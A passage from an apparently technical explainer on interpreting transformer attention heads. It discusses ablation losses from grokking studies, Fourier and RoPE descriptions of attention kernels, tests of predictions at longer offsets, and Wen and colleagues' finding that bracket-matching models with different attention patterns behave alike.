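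The restricted loss is open to the same objection, since its filter mixes the outputs for training pairs and new pairs. But in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, this loss stayed high while the model was memorizing, so averaging alone didn't produce a low loss there. The excluded loss is less open to the objection. Removing all the waves in $a+b$ leaves the lookup table's stored answers intact, so the table still gets 30% of all pairs right. The same removal reduced the trained transformers' accuracy to an average of 1.7%, so even their answers to training pairs depended on the waves.

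Janati and colleagues also averaged only over unseen pairs, excluding the pair under test. This removes any contribution from the lookup table. Just before the five collapses, the transformers still scored 98–100%, so their outputs for unseen pairs did contain the answer, although the filter still did the grouping.

Averaging a head's logits along diagonals raises a similar problem. On a ring of positions, this keeps exactly the terms that depend only on $i-j$, so any matrix has an offset-only kernel afterwards, whether or not the head behaves that way. This is an inference from the same identity; Janati and colleagues did not test it on attention.

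Suppose a head on 128 positions gives the previous token a logit of 20 at 30% of queries, and every other logit is zero. The head then attends uniformly at the other 70% of queries. Averaging the logits gives a kernel with a logit of 6 at offset 1, which would put 76% of the attention on the previous token at every query. If the task needs the previous token, substituting this kernel could lower the loss even though it misdescribes the head. A simple safeguard is to estimate the kernel from half the queries and compare its weights with the individual attention rows of the other half.

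### Predicting new lengths and offsets

All the tests so far can use the same range of positions used to produce the description. A stronger test is to fit the waves at short offsets and use them to predict the logits at longer offsets.

A DFT is unsuitable for predicting attention at longer distances from nearby tokens. A DFT over 64 offsets always predicts the same value at offset 64 as at offset 0. For a kernel that decays as $e^{-r/8}$, it would predict 1 at offset 64, where the true value is about 0.0003. RoPE's frequencies are part of the architecture, so amplitudes and phases fitted to nearby tokens imply values at every distance, as long as the queries and keys stay the same. A smooth curve fitted to the same short range is a good baseline for comparison.

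A previous-token head that relies heavily on RoPE's fastest pair should also favour offset 45, because that pair nearly returns to its peak 44 tokens later. The faint extra diagonals in Qwen3-8B fit this kind of prediction. Changing the frequencies is a more direct test. In the small network of Wu and colleagues, halving all the frequencies moved attention towards the more distant target.

Models with learned position vectors have no vectors for positions beyond their training length, so the test has to use held-out offsets or queries within that length.

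### When attention patterns differ but behaviour doesn't

A correct description of one head may still explain little of what the model computes. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on sequences of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, the model must know the last open bracket that is still unmatched, and the obvious method is to attend to that bracket.

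All the models reached at least 97% accuracy, but most didn't attend this way. Wen and colleagues trained 40 models from different random starting weights and compared their second-layer attention patterns on the same input. The sum of squared differences between two patterns averaged 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. The trained patterns therefore differed almost as much as random ones. Models whose attention was fixed to be uniform did even better, with over 99% accuracy.

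Uniform attention can work because the contributions of a matched pair of brackets can cancel. The average then contains only the contributions of the start marker and the unmatched brackets, and the feed-forward layer can compute the answer from that. Wen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the first layer, a two-layer model needs this cancellation, which they call balance, to handle sequences of any length. Many attention patterns satisfy this condition.

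Models can behave the same way even when their attention patterns have very different spectra. A uniform attention row has all its power in the constant term, while a random row has power at every frequency. If the spectra of equally accurate models vary this much between seeds, the task probably doesn't require any particular one of them.

Scrambling the attention of a trained model may still harm it, because each model's later layers learned together with its own pattern. Only an ablation in that model can show whether it depends on the pattern. How much the patterns vary also depends on the rest of the network. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer's output to contain only the type and depth of each bracket, the average difference fell to 0.24 for one encoding of these features.

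The models were trained on sequences of fewer than 28 tokens, and Wen and colleagues also tested them on sequences of 400 to 500. Models further from balance tended to be less accurate on these long sequences, and training that encouraged balance improved their accuracy. A comparable test of a Fourier description would be whether the waves measured on short sequences predict which seeds produce models that fail on longer ones.
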